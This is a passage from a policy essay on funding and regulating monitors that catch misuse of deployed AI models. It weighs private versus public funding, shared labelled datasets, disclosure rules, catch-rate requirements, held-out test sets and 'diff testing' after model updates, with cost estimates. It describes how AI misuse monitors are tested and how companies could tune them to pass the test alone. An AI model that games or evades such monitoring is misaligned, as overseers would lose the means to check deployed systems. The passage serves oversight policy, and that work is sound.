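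But this sign isn't reliable, because customers pay for benefits to themselves. A discovery that protects the public, or shows researchers that a common method is wrong, may bring the vendor little money. A private dictionary also restricts later research, much as Celera's gene data did, and outsiders can't easily check its latents. These are good reasons to fund audits and research publicly, but they don't show that the public should pay for a bank's everyday monitoring.

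A large bank can hire people to build a monitor, but a small deployer such as a rural clinic probably can't. If the clinic uses a closed model, the developer is the natural provider, because it can train one monitor and run it for every customer. The clinic would still have to test whether that monitor works on its own patients' questions.

Deployers can also share labelled examples without sharing a tool, even if they use different models. Suppose a common set of cyber-misuse examples costs $1 million to build and $100,000 to update for each new version, for a total of $1.4 million over five versions. If it saves each deployment $50,000 per version, six deployments are enough to cover its cost.

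### What a regulator could require instead

A regulator that wants safer deployments could, without buying any tool, require companies to disclose what they do, test how well their systems work, or repeat those tests after an update.

Disclosure costs the least. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that AI companies could be required to report how they use interpretability to test models before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to design a standard format so that readers can compare the reports. The reports should include failed tests and rejected methods as well as successes. But even a good report can't show that a hospital's AI assistant is safe for that hospital's patients.

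A performance requirement deals with this more directly. The regulator could require a deployer to catch at least 90% of a specified kind of harm while flagging no more than 1% of ordinary use. The deployer could meet the standard with a probe, a dictionary, a second language model or human reviewers, and could switch as interpretability methods improve. If a regulator had required SAEs in 2024, companies might now have to maintain them even where a probe worked better.

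The tests need enough cases to be fair. With 500 harmful examples, a monitor that catches 92% of harmful requests would by chance score below 90% about one time in 20. The regulator should also keep some examples secret and replace them regularly, or companies may build monitors that work only on the test. It would need a separate test for each field, since a monitor's results on malware requests don't show how well it works on medical advice.

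The Action Plan gives US regulators some support for this approach. It recommends that they explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and it calls for NIST to lead work on standards for particular fields, including healthcare and energy. But it directs agencies to remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, so new federal duties for deployers seem less likely than new tests under existing law. The Wilson Center found that CAISI had evaluated several models, but that the public record didn't yet show how other agencies used the results.

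A regulator should also require companies to repeat their tests when the model changes. DARPA's research plan includes "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions to find out what changed and how the risk changed with it. A deployer could run its own examples through both versions and keep the results for inspectors. If the developer controls the update, it would have to give deployers notice and keep the old version running long enough for them to test the new one.

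These duties have costs too, even though they don't appear in the regulator's budget. If testing costs $20,000 per version for 1,000 deployments with five versions each, the total is $100 million. If the regulator spends $2 million on common test cases and scoring software, and this reduces the testing cost to $5,000 per version, the total falls to $27 million. Operators could still add their own examples, and a small clinic could afford to run the tests.
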